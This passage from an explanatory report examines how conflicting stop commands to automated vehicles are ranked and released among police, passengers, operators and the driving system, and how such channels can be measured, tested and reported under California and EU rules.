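The Regulation also lets manufacturers choose most of their own protections. It does not require two people to approve a stop, cap the number of cars that one account can disable or give outsiders access to the log. It addresses attacks on vehicles, so it largely does not cover a police officer who sends a correctly signed command without lawful grounds. A country that wants remote stopping would have to write those limits into its police law and require the carmaker's system to enforce them.

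## Deciding which command prevails and who may restart the vehicle

A remote stop command can be validly signed and lawful and still conflict with another equally genuine command. An officer may hold up a hand while the passenger asks the car to drive on, or a fire chief may order a district cleared while a car is waiting there with a sick passenger. The car may have only a second or two to respond, so the designer has to decide in advance which command prevails.

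### What laws and standards already decide

No published law or standard appears to rank all the ways of commanding an automated vehicle to stop. Existing rules mostly deal with two parties at a time. Under Regulation 157, a driver who brakes harder than the system overrides it. German law allows a vehicle to reject a dangerous manoeuvre ordered by its technical supervisor, and California's draft rules would require remote staff to obey the police during a traffic stop. The British proposal on the UN rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers instructions from road safety agents but does not rank agents, passengers and operators.

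Voluntary US guidance may eventually address part of this question. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on topics for new guidance on automated driving, and GlobalAutoRegs lists interactions with emergency responders among the possible chapters. Comments are open until 31 July 2027.

The rules on restarting a stopped vehicle are more developed, but they differ. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare them for privately owned cars. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after the ADS, a person on board or a remote worker confirms that the cause has gone. ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, always requires a human to be involved before the vehicle resumes, so a car that restarts after only its ADS has checked could comply with the EU rules but not with the standard.

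According to *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026), Germany's technical supervisor must also investigate what triggered the manoeuvre and whether it was necessary, and document the findings, before the vehicle leaves the stopped state. In Switzerland, only a driver at the vehicle may move it if the ADS cannot leave that state by itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers only automated valet parking, lets a car leave the stopped state if someone switches it to manual and drives it.

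Kröger and Brettin find nothing in these rules on what to do when the cause cannot be removed, or when the car has only partly failed, for example by losing its backup power supply. They conclude that most thinking on the subject covers only what happens until the car stops.

### Four ways to combine the channels

A designer can choose among four general rules. Collision avoidance has to stay active under all of them, since nobody should be able to order a car to hit someone.

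A fixed ranking of parties might put the police first, then the operator, the passenger and the ADS. The car would obey the highest-ranking party that had given a command. This works well in an ordinary traffic stop. If a passenger who is late for a flight tells the car to leave, it stays because the officer outranks the passenger. The rule gives an immediate answer and is easy for officers to learn. But the car would give police rank to anyone who seemed to be an officer, so a man in a reflective jacket would outrank the woman in the taxi. The more strictly the car followed the ranking, the more control he would gain by posing as an officer.

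If the most cautious command always takes priority, any order to stop or stay overrides any order to move. This protects a firefighter who is reaching under a car when a remote worker, who cannot see him, tells it to drive on. The rule fails when standing still is dangerous. If a car is on a level crossing with a train approaching, a nervous passenger's order to stop would override the operator's order to move. The rule also means that a car blocking an ambulance cannot move until everyone who ordered it to stay withdraws the order.

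A ranking can also change with the situation. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) gives a mathematical version for the driver and the ADS. When the ADS calculates a high enough probability that it will soon exceed its design limits, it alerts the driver and compares the expected performance of manual and automated driving. If manual driving scores higher, the driver takes over. If automated driving scores higher, as it might when the driver is half asleep, neither option is good. The car then enters an emergency mode, whereas a fixed ranking that put the driver first would have handed over control.

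This method is weak because the car has to classify the situation correctly. Cruise's software misclassified the collision in San Francisco, so it applied its rule for clearing the lane while a woman was under the car. A ranking that depends on the car's classification is also hard for an officer to predict, because the same raised hand may produce different results on different streets.

The last option is to refer every conflict to the operator. Its staff can look through the cameras, speak to the passenger and telephone the dispatcher, as the taxi scene requires. But a moving car travels too far while it waits for an answer, and answers can be delayed when hundreds of cars send requests at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. The operator also loses money on a stationary car and attracts complaints when the car blocks traffic, so it may be too ready to restart the car.

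Each of these rules suits a different part of the problem. Under this proposal, the car follows the most cautious command when starting a stop, and a fixed ranking determines which command can end the stop. The stopping place depends on the situation, and the operator resolves any conflicts that remain once the car is stationary.

### Many may stop the car, few may release it

Under this asymmetric rule, many parties may request a stop, fewer may hold the car still, and the fewest may release it. Release is the most restricted because a wrong release can cause irreversible harm by crushing a person who is leaning into the car, while a wrong stop usually causes a delay of a few minutes and can be corrected.

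Suppose the passenger, the operator and the ADS each notice 80% of dangers. If any of them can stop the car, it fails to stop for a danger only when all three miss the danger, which happens in 0.8% of cases if they miss things independently. Letting any of them stop the car also leads to more false stops. If each party wrongly stops the car on 1% of trips, about 3% of trips include a false stop.

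By the same arithmetic, a wrong release is more likely if any one of the three can release the car alone. If each wrongly judges that it is safe to move in 1% of cases, almost 3% of the decisions could go wrong. If at least two must agree before the car moves, the figure falls to about three in 10,000.

That last number is too optimistic. Kröger and Brettin point out that a remote worker learns about a stationary car mainly from the car's own sensors. If a camera doesn't show the person under the bumper, the ADS and the worker will probably make the same mistake. A second opinion from someone standing next to the car is much more useful.

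The rule fails when an attacker's aim is to stop the car, whether for a minute to rob someone or all afternoon as a protest. Letting more parties stop the car gives attackers more ways to do it, and restricting who may release it makes their victims wait longer. Stopping a car can also take much less time than releasing it. If a prankster can stop a car every ten seconds by raising an arm, and a worker needs two minutes to release each one, one prankster can keep 12 workers busy.

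Separating a stop from a hold removes part of a prankster's advantage. A stop made on one unconfirmed sign should end automatically once the car's path is clear and no second sign has appeared. Only a confirmed authority should be able to turn it into a hold that continues after the signal ends. The prankster then delays each car by a few seconds and takes up no worker's time. When an officer's patrol car is parked behind the vehicle, it serves as the second sign, so the officer doesn't have to do anything extra.

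A stop that expires on its own does not help against a robber who stays in front of the car, because the car must not hit him. It also does not help against a false command to a whole fleet, which does its harm within seconds. Strict authentication and limits on how many vehicles one command can reach have to guard against that harm before the question of release arises.

### What research designs have tried

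Researchers have built this asymmetry into several designs for passing control between a vehicle and a remote supervisor. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) includes a diagram with two stopped states. In the first, the ADS is on and has worked out a path but waits for the remote operator's permission to move. In the second, the ADS is off, and if the car cannot continue, a field worker has to fetch it. The ADS or the remote operator can trigger a stop. The authors think a fleet manager could also do so, since it takes little time, but they doubt whether someone watching the whole fleet would know enough about one car.

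If the remote operator tries to guide the car out of the first stopped state and fails, perhaps because the network is poor, the car stays where it is. Wolf and colleagues say German law on automated vehicles prohibits remote driving, so they also produced a version of the diagram without that path. They based the diagram on published research and expert discussions, and say it still needs testing in real operation. In it, they assume that every minimal risk manoeuvre ends safely, which did not happen in San Francisco.

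Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) built and drove the design they describe in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. The design has four modes: full automated driving, limited automated driving, remote manual driving and emergency stop. A separate monitoring program on the vehicle triggers the emergency stop if an obstacle enters a calculated safety zone or if the camera image becomes too blurred. The remote operator can also trigger the stop and is the only one who can end it.

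The team first ran a delivery route with a one-eighth scale model car on a track of black mats. When a dustbin narrowed the road, the car stopped, and the operator switched it to the limited mode, which accepts a smaller safety distance. When a person playing with a ball blocked the road, the operator waited for the person to leave. When fallen leaves blocked the lens, someone on the spot had to wipe them off before the operator checked the picture and restored automated driving, so the release involved two parties, one of whom could see the car directly.

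The researchers then drove a full-size electric vehicle towards a fixed object on a test track in Brunswick, Germany, at reported speeds of 5 to 20 m/s, and covered its camera with a translucent bag. They report that the system detected the object and requested an emergency stop 1 m before impact. Taken literally, that is too late, because stopping within a metre from 5 m/s requires a deceleration of 12.5 m/s², more than good tyres achieve on a dry road. Either the speeds or the distance must therefore mean something else.

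Their software also suits formal verification, in which a program checks every state the system can reach for rule violations. The proof would hold only if the delay between car and control centre were negligible. It would show that the logic has no overlooked way out of the emergency stop, but not whether the operator is right to use the permitted one. The parties who can give commands do not include police officers or passengers.

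Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2024), in *Trajectory Guidance*, tested a prototype driverless taxi on a track near Aachen, with passengers and a safety driver on board. The remote operator draws a path on a screen, and the vehicle checks that the path is feasible and safe. The operator then reviews it again, in case the traffic has changed, before approving it. The operator took the taxi 14 times through a mock construction site about 60 m long, seven times with drawn paths and seven with a steering wheel and pedals, at an average of just over 4 km/h.

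Either the operator or the vehicle could trigger an emergency stop, and the taxi then waited for a new path or the end of the session. The stop began about 70 ms after the operator pressed the button. The vehicle also stopped by itself if it lost the connection for 80 ms. Nobody needed an emergency stop during the demonstration, so these figures come from earlier development tests. At 5 km/h, a car moves about 11 cm in 80 ms. The trial used a private mobile network, and on a busy public one an 80 ms limit could make the car stop repeatedly.

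*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) also focuses mainly on lost connections. It notes that a German regulation on remotely driven vehicles requires a system for minimal risk manoeuvres without specifying what that system must be able to do. A car that just brakes in its lane when the link fails may be hit from behind. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) proposes a strict rule that would allow remote help only where the vehicle can still reach an adequate stop by itself. This would rule out remote rescue for some badly damaged cars, so somebody would have to go to them.

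*Multi-Stage Operation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Patel, Boyer and Singh, 2021), a patent assigned to the delivery company Udelv, also describes a design that keeps some safety functions on the vehicle. The car pulls over or slows down before a remote operator takes control, and features such as emergency braking can stay active afterwards. The patent reports no test of the design.

### When staying is riskier than moving

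Among these designs, Kröger and Brettin's covers the decision to restart in the most detail. They listed nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and, for five of them, drew decision trees of yes-or-no questions that a remote worker might face. Many branches ended with the car returning to traffic temporarily, sometimes with a partly defective ADS. In some, the worker had to choose between staying in an unacceptable place and taking an unacceptable risk by moving.

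There is a strong reason to move a car stopped in a motorway lane to the hard shoulder. But the connection could fail halfway, the fault could make the car swerve into the next lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to move. It may be safer to leave a car that is already on the shoulder there, even when it works perfectly again, because it would have to rejoin fast traffic from a standstill. The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants and include no real risk values.

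As an invented example, suppose a car stopped in a motorway lane has a 1 in 500 chance of being hit each minute, and driving the impaired car to the shoulder carries a one-time risk of 1 in 200. Moving is then safer if help will take more than two and a half minutes. On a quiet street, where the chance of being hit might be 1 in 50,000 each minute, the car could wait about four hours before moving became safer. The operator should therefore first ask how long the car will have to stand there.

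### A proposed state machine

A state machine lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The state machine proposed below extends the research designs to passengers, drivers and emergency services, and nobody has tested it as a whole. "Stopped" means the car is stationary and may request permission to leave. "Held" means it must stay until a named party releases it. "Released" means it has permission to leave but has not yet moved.

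| Change of state | Who may trigger it | Check required | If communication fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to stopping | Driver, passenger, apparent officer, operator or ADS | One plausible sign; a valid signature on a remote command | A driverless car goes to the first suitable place and parks |
| Stopping to driving | Passenger in the first seconds, operator, or ADS if the sign proves false | No other reason to stop remains | The car completes the stop |
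| Stopping to stopped | ADS | Speed is zero and the brake is on | The car stops as planned |
| Stopped to held | Police, fire or ambulance crew, operator, or ADS after a collision | A second sign of office or a confirmed caller; none after a collision | An open door keeps the car still |
| Stopped to released | ADS after a brief pause in traffic, otherwise the operator | Cause gone, doors shut, nobody touching the car or under it | The car stays, but may creep out of a dangerous place after 30 seconds if its path is clear |
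| Held to released | The service that ordered the hold, with the operator; the operator alone if no service did | Confirmed identity, then the same checks of the car | The car stays, and responders may move it by hand |
| Released to driving | ADS | Path clear, and permission less than 10 seconds old | The permission lapses and the car returns to its previous state |
| Driving or stopping to moved by hand | Driver | A deliberate input, as in any takeover | No link needed |
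| Stopped or held to moved by hand | A responder whom the operator has authorised, or a driver if no service is holding the car | Badge or confirmed caller for the responder | A physical key unlocks a slow, short-range mode |
| Moved by hand to held | The person who moved it | Parking brake on | The car stays held |

The released state is needed because someone can walk in front of the car after the operator's check but before the car moves. The European Commission's valet parking rules include a test for this. The tester places a small object near the stationary car, which must not start until the object is gone. A ten-second limit on permission also keeps a delayed message from moving the car after the scene has changed.

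Most of the defaults keep the car still or let it finish what it was doing. The exception is a car in a dangerous place, such as a junction, which may creep out when nobody answers. This conflicts with ISO 23793-1 if the car has reached a minimal risk condition there, because it would move again without human involvement. To comply, a designer could let a passenger give permission, if one is on board and fit to do so, but an empty car would have to wait. The exception does not apply after a collision, because the car is held.

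### Six conflicts

The six cases below apply the proposed state machine. The times are calculations or assumptions unless they come from a rule.

If a Level 3 car on a motorway detects a patrol car behind it and starts to pull over, the driver can override the stop by taking the wheel and accelerating. The car switches to manual control, so the driver's command prevails. The driver may have seen a lorry that the sensors missed, or may doubt that the police are real, but is responsible for the decision, as in any other car. The override takes a second or two and ends a stop that would have taken about 38 seconds. The car should announce that it has detected a police signal, record the override and keep automated driving off until the stop is over. There is still a risk of a chase. But if a fire crew has already put the car on hold after a crash, pressing the accelerator should not move it,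 because someone may be underneath.

Suppose someone impersonating a police officer flashes blue lights behind a robotaxi carrying a lone passenger on a dark road. One sign, such as the lights, is enough for the car to begin stopping, but where it stops depends on the situation. Here it heads slowly for a lit place while the operator calls the dispatcher. If the dispatcher knows of no patrol there, the operator cancels the stop and asks for a real patrol to be sent. The check takes about a minute and would delay a genuine officer too. The impostor cannot turn the stop into a hold, because a hold requires confirmation. But he can still block the road with his own car, and a dispatcher may not know about an officer from a neighbouring force.

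If people surround the car, it stops because it must not hit them. Shouting from outside does not put it on hold, so the ADS may leave without anyone's consent as soon as a clear route opens. Until then, the doors stay locked and the operator calls the police. A passenger's request to drive on does not let the car push through the crowd. If no gap appears, the passenger has to wait for the police, which could take ten minutes. An open door also keeps the car still, which protects responders but means that an attacker who forces a door open has in effect obtained a hold. Letting the car creep away with a door open would free the passenger, but it could also drag someone who was trying to get out. The operator should be able to allow this only at walking pace and with a clear view of that side, and even then it may go wrong.

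A passenger presses stop in a tunnel while the car is travelling at 40 mph, 600 m from the exit. The car accepts the command at once, says it will stop after the exit, and opens a call. It reaches the exit in 34 seconds, whereas stopping in its lane would have taken about 4.5 seconds. The longer wait avoids a stop where traffic may hit the car and smoke cannot escape. The rule to wait for the exit has to be in the car's map, because the operator may be unreachable underground. If a smoke detector in the cabin goes off, the car should stop at the nearest lay-by or emergency exit, or in its lane if it cannot reach one within seconds. The remaining risk is a danger that no sensor detects, such as an assault by another passenger, which could continue for the whole 34 seconds.

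Suppose a robotaxi has hit a traffic cone and is holding itself still when an ambulance comes up behind it and needs it moved. A paramedic presses the voice button and checks under the car for people while waiting. If the remote worker answers in 30 seconds, checks the cameras in 15 and sends the command in two, and the ADS takes five to start, the car moves aside after 52 seconds. The worker skips the identity check because a false request would gain the caller only a few metres of movement. The car returns to its hold at the kerb. If the police are holding the car at a crime scene, an officer there should also have to agree, and should normally do so when a life is at stake. The paramedic may check too quickly and miss someone. If the link is down, moving the car by hand will probably take longer than 52 seconds.

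Suppose a robotaxi has pulled over with an unconscious passenger when the fire service orders all automated vehicles out of the district. The operator sends the rest of the fleet away and calls the dispatcher about this car. If an ambulance is close, the car stays where it is. If not, it leaves by a route the dispatcher has confirmed and heads to a place where the ambulance can meet it. California gives the operator two minutes to direct its fleet, which is enough time for a one-minute call. However, the state's law makes no exception for medical emergencies, so the car may stay only if the official who issued the directive permits it. If nobody can reach the dispatcher, the car should leave the zone because a fire may be about to arrive, provided that its doors are shut and nobody is treating the passenger. Leaving may take the passenger away from a nearby ambulance.

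## Testing the channels and weighing speed against misuse

Most of the times given for those six cases are calculated or assumed. Before relying on them, an operator has to measure how each channel performs, including how often it stops a car that should have kept going.

### What to measure

Six measurements apply to every channel: the time from a request to the first braking, the time to standstill, the share of genuine requests that fail, the number of wrongful stops, the number of vehicles one bad command can affect, and the time to release.

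Response time should be measured from the moment the person acts. Measuring it from when the software recognises a raised hand leaves out the delay before recognition and every case in which the car never detected the officer. The car's own log cannot supply those missed cases, so the operator needs an outside record, such as roadside video or the dispatcher's call log. Release time should be measured from the moment the reason for the stop has gone, so that a car is faulted for waiting 40 minutes after a fire crew has left but not for waiting 40 minutes while the crew finishes its work.

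Operators should report the longest wait as well as the average, because an average can hide a very long wait. Dispatchers' 31 calls to Waymo during the San Francisco power cut lasted almost six minutes on average. A briefing for a legislative hearing, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), adds that one caller stayed on hold for 53 minutes. If the average includes that call, the other 30 averaged about four minutes.

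| Channel | The clock starts when | A genuine request fails when | A stop is wrongful when | One bad command can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's controls | The driver brakes or steers | The system keeps control | A knee or a bag triggers it | One car |
| Passenger's stop control | The passenger reaches for it | The passenger cannot work it, or the car drives on | A child or a prankster presses it | One car |
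| Police signal | The officer raises a hand or switches on the lights | The car drives past | The signal is for someone else, or the sender is an impostor | Every car that detects it |
| Manual override | The responder asks for control | Staff refuse or do not answer | A thief or prankster gets control | One car |
| Request through the operator | The caller dials | Staff refuse or do not answer | Staff believe a false caller | As many cars as the worker's account allows |
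| Zone directive | The official sends it | A car enters the zone or stays there | There is no emergency, or the zone is too large | Every car in or near the zone |
| Remote disabling | The police or owner ask for it | The command expires before it arrives | It reaches the wrong car | As many cars as the account allows |
| Decision of the ADS | The fault begins | The car drives on with the fault | The fault does not exist | Every car with the same software |

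### When a check is worth its delay

A simple model can show whether a check on a stop channel does more good than harm. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose passengers make 20 genuine stop requests and 200 wrongful ones in every million trips. Each wrongful stop does 1 unit of harm, which represents a few minutes' delay and a small risk that someone hits the car from behind. The operator is considering a check that blocks 80% of the wrongful requests, which would prevent 160 units of harm per million trips.

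The check also delays every genuine request by *d* seconds, and each second does 0.5 unit of harm. It refuses 2% of genuine requests. Each refusal counts as 100 units of harm because the passenger may be in a burning car, so refusals add an average of 2 units per genuine request. Together, the delays and refusals do 20 × (0.5*d* + 2) units of harm, which is below 160 only if *d* is less than 12 seconds.

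A button that takes two seconds longer to press would add 60 units of harm and pass easily, provided it really blocked 80% of wrongful requests. A call that staff take 30 seconds to answer would add 340 units, more than twice the harm it would prevent.

The same calculation works for other numbers. It divides the harm prevented by the number of genuine requests, subtracts the average harm from refusals per request, and divides the result by the harm per second of delay. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

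| Input changed | The check pays if the delay is under |
|---|---|
| None | 12 s |
| It refuses 5% of genuine requests | 6 s |
| It refuses 8% of genuine requests | It never pays |
| Passengers make 60 genuine requests | 1.3 s |
| Passengers make only 50 wrongful requests | It never pays |
| Each wrongful stop does 5 units of harm, as it might on a fast road | 76 s |
| Each second of delay does 2 units of harm | 3 s |
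| The car slows gently during the check, so each second does 0.2 unit | 30 s |

At a refusal rate of 8%, even an instant check does as much harm as it prevents. Shortening a check from ten seconds to five may make it worse if the change also makes it harder for a frightened or disabled passenger to pass.

The model assumes that every second of delay is equally harmful, which is rarely true. Suppose a passenger in a car travelling at 30 mph sees someone lying in the road 60 m ahead, whom the sensors have missed. A controlled stop at 4 m/s² must begin within 2.8 seconds to avoid hitting the person, so a two-second check does no harm, but a four-second check leads to a collision. The model also assumes that the number of wrongful requests stays the same, although pranksters may make more once they learn that a channel has no check.

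The harm of a wrongful stop varies just as widely. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo car that drove onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 because of a routing error. The car was not qualified for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 m past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles joined the road and passed it safely. After two minutes and 18 seconds, a fifth tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 m) onto the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain.

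An average of 1 unit could therefore come from hundreds of almost harmless stops and one very serious crash. Operators should run the model separately for fast roads and city streets, since a check that is too slow on one may be worthwhile on the other.

### Why averages mislead for wide-reaching channels

Averages are least useful for a channel that reaches many cars. If a single command can halt 2,000 vehicles and someone misuses it once in 1,000 years, the average is two wrongful stops a year. A passenger button that wrongly stops two cars a year has the same average, so the two channels would be equivalent in the model.

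Two single stops on different days cause two short delays, and a remote worker can deal with each immediately. But if 2,000 cars stop together, 40 workers who each need one minute per car take 50 minutes to release them all. Meanwhile, the cars block one another, ambulances, and the tow trucks that might clear them.

The operator probably will not detect this danger from its own record. If misuse occurs on average once in 1,000 years, there is a 99% chance of none in a given decade. The operator would need about 3,000 years without misuse to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher.

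A wide-reaching channel therefore needs a limit on its worst event as well as a low average. The operator can base the limit on its staffing. Forty workers can release 400 cars in ten minutes, so if a city can tolerate blocked lanes for that long, no account should be able to halt more than 400 cars in any ten minutes. The limit has to cover all of an account's commands together, or an attacker could get around it by sending five in a row. It would also slow a justified fleet-wide stop, so the operator needs the separate procedure with senior approval for those cases.

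### What the public figures show

Real rates should replace the invented ones, but few are public. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* compiles Waymo's filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. In the last quarter of 2025, customers requested 3.9 million trips and Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of them. There were 130 complaints and 71 collisions per million trips. The published summary has no figures for stop requests.

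At the model's rates, a company that made 3.7 million trips in a quarter would receive about 74 genuine requests and 740 wrongful ones. Its staff could review every request and replace the guesses with real data within those three months.

Crash reports are a poor substitute because they omit every stop that blocked someone without a collision, and many of the stops they do include may have been correct. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that 82 of the 186 Waymo crashes reported in Los Angeles County so far in 2026 happened while the Waymo was stopped. Understanding AI reviewed 78 more serious Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, and in 24 of them another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind while it waited at a stop sign or traffic light.

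The review found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious, which is a reason to take wrongful stops seriously. However, it relied on Waymo's own reports to NHTSA, which would not include a car that ignored an officer without hitting anything.

The evidence that genuine requests fail comes from individual accounts. In May 2026 a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove into a freeway construction zone near San Francisco. As the car travelled at 70 mph, "no one was picking up", Slade told a television station (The Washington Times, 2026). According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were creating a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back all the traffic behind them. The DMV cited this incident and one other when it barred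 Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Both kinds of failure therefore occur, but these accounts cannot show how often.

A good overall safety record does not show that a fleet responds reliably to police either, because a fleet could have very few crashes and still ignore one police signal in ten. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. But its president, David Harkey, said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data collection system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

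Some of the missing figures exist but are not public. The CPUC has companies report "stoppage events", stops of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In a filing with the commission, Waymo (2026) disclosed the number for the day of the power cut but still claimed that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports are confidential.

False-alarm rates from trains, lifts and phones could give a plausible range, but they need converting first. A train carriage may have a hundred people within reach of a handle, whereas a robotaxi carries only a few. Phones that detect car crashes have called emergency services when skiers fell, so the rate also depends on where people take the device. A useful comparison would use controls that take similar effort to operate and count false alarms per hour that each person spends near them.

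### How to test the channels

The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their systems work through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, according to UN News. California asks companies to describe their safety case. The California DMV draft of January 2026 lists what it should cover, including the average and maximum delays on the link to remote staff and how the company tests its incident plans. But the DMV explained in its final statement that companies need only describe how their evidence supports the case, not submit all of it. An assessor who wants to rely on a result should ask to see the tests.

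Track trials suit the channels that depend on detection. An actor in police uniform can signal to the car from measured distances, in daylight, in rain and at night with a torch. Other actors should hail taxis or wave to friends so that testers can also count false stops. An outside camera records when each gesture begins. Tests of the passenger's button need people who have never seen the cabin, including some who can use only one hand, and the alarm should come as a surprise to them.

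A tester needs about 150 trials in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a channel fails less than 2% of the time, which is the refusal rate in the model. A channel that fails one time in ten would still pass ten demonstrations in a row about 35% of the time. The 150 trials also have to resemble real use, since repeating one easy gesture in sunshine shows little about how well the channel works in fog.

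Drills with police and fire crews test what happens after the car has stopped. They are most informative when the officers have not trained on that company's car and are working a night shift, and when the operator's staff get no advance notice. Some callers should be impostors with a plausible name and badge number. The drills then measure both how many genuine callers the staff refuse and how many impostors they believe, which matters because neither number means much without the other. In one drill, the officer should walk away without releasing the car, to test whether it stays stopped.

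An operator can test for overload by replaying a real surge in simulation, such as the one described in Waymo's filing on the power cut. During the outage, 829 of Waymo's cars operated in the affected area at some point. Requests for help began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. It has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. A test should also use a different cause, such as fallen trees after a storm, because an alert that counts only dark signals might miss it. To find the operator's limit, the tester should keep adding requests until the queue starts to grow, and have dispatchers telephone at the same time.

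Security testers should start with the kind of access real intruders have had, such as a colleague's password. They can try to send a command to the wrong car, repeat an old one, or persuade a worker to skip a check. The main result is the number of vehicles they could have stopped before a limit or a person blocked the attack. They should use simulated or parked cars, since a successful attack on moving ones would cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

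Testers should cut the communication link in a separate trial for each state in the proposed state machine: driving, stopping, held, and released but not yet moving. They should test partial failures as thoroughly as total ones. If the car can receive commands but not confirm them, a worker may send the same command again. When the link returns, testers should check that the car ignores any command that expired during the outage. One trial should disconnect many cars at once, as a citywide network failure would.

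The six conflicts described earlier can serve as scripts for tests that combine channels. A car may respond correctly to an officer and to a passenger in separate trials but release itself when both give commands within the same second.

### California's new reports

California's rules of April 2026 will soon require operators to report cases of "vehicle immobilization" on public roads. The State Assembly's overview defines this as a stop in an active travel lane after which a driverless car cannot continue by itself, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. According to the overview, the DMV had previously learned of such events only from social media and the news.

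Each report must include the road's speed limit, how many minutes passed before a person drove the car, and what staff tried first. It must also state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on railway tracks, and whether other cars from the same company were immobilised at the same time. The January draft counts such cars together if they are within 50 m of one another.

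Under the California DMV's adopted rules, companies with deployed Level 4 or 5 vehicles report every quarter, starting with the first full quarter after the rules took effect. They also report mileage, so anyone with both sets of figures can calculate a rate. For privately owned cars, manufacturers may leave out the date, time and location. Without those details, no one can match a stop with a fire department's records.

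The new immobilisation reports should show how long the worst blockages last and whether they cluster, but they will leave out most long stops. On the day of the power cut, Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, so the reports would have left out at least that share. Fewer than 64 needed someone to retrieve the car, and these included cars parked out of the way of traffic.

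The CPUC's definition has the opposite fault of counting too many stops. Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge or a stopped vehicle ahead. Publishing both counts would give a range that probably contains the true number of harmful stops.

Neither count shows who ordered a stop. An earlier version of the rules would have required companies with testing permits to name the party that started each "disengagement" (an occasion when automated driving ends), with passengers and police among the options, but the DMV had struck this out by January 2026. It replaced the disengagement reports because they covered many routine events and, in its view, gave no meaningful safety insight. That is a fair criticism of the total number of disengagements, but the breakdown by party would have helped to show how people use the stop channels.

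Two other records may fill part of the gap. Companies with testing permits must report hard braking and the type of object that triggered it, and the January draft's options include "no recognized object", which likely indicates a wrongful stop. But the requirement covers only braking that exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second, slows the car by at least 3 m/s, and occurs on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Companies would not have to report a wrongful stop at 4 m/s² or one on a 25 mph street.

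Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when an automated car appears to break traffic law. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. According to the Assembly's overview, police need not send the DMV a copy. The DMV may therefore be unable to tell whether a company has forwarded every notice, unless police forces keep a count to compare.

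### A checklist for assessors

An assessor can look for the following signs in logs, test results and outside records. Each is a reason to examine individual cases, though none proves a failure.

| Possible failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Cars miss genuine police signals | Police notices or complaints that match nothing in the car's log |
| The operator starts the clock too late | Response times in the log are shorter than those on outside video |
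| Staff refuse genuine callers | The same caller rings back within minutes, or responders break a window |
| Passengers trigger the stop control by accident | Many cancel within seconds, mostly in one model of car |
| Pranksters have found a weak channel | Stops cluster at one place and time of day |
| Remote staff cannot handle a surge | The longest wait grows while the typical wait barely changes |
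| One account has too much reach | A security tester exceeds the limit, or a large command has only one approver |
| Cars leave too early | A car moves with a door open, or before the officer has confirmed the release |
| Cars stay too long | Many minutes pass between the end of the cause and the release |
| A lost connection freezes the fleet | Many cars stop within the same minute during a network fault |
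| Cars obey outdated commands | A car stops or moves just after its connection returns |
| The figures hide long stops | Reported immobilisations fall while stops of two minutes or more rise |
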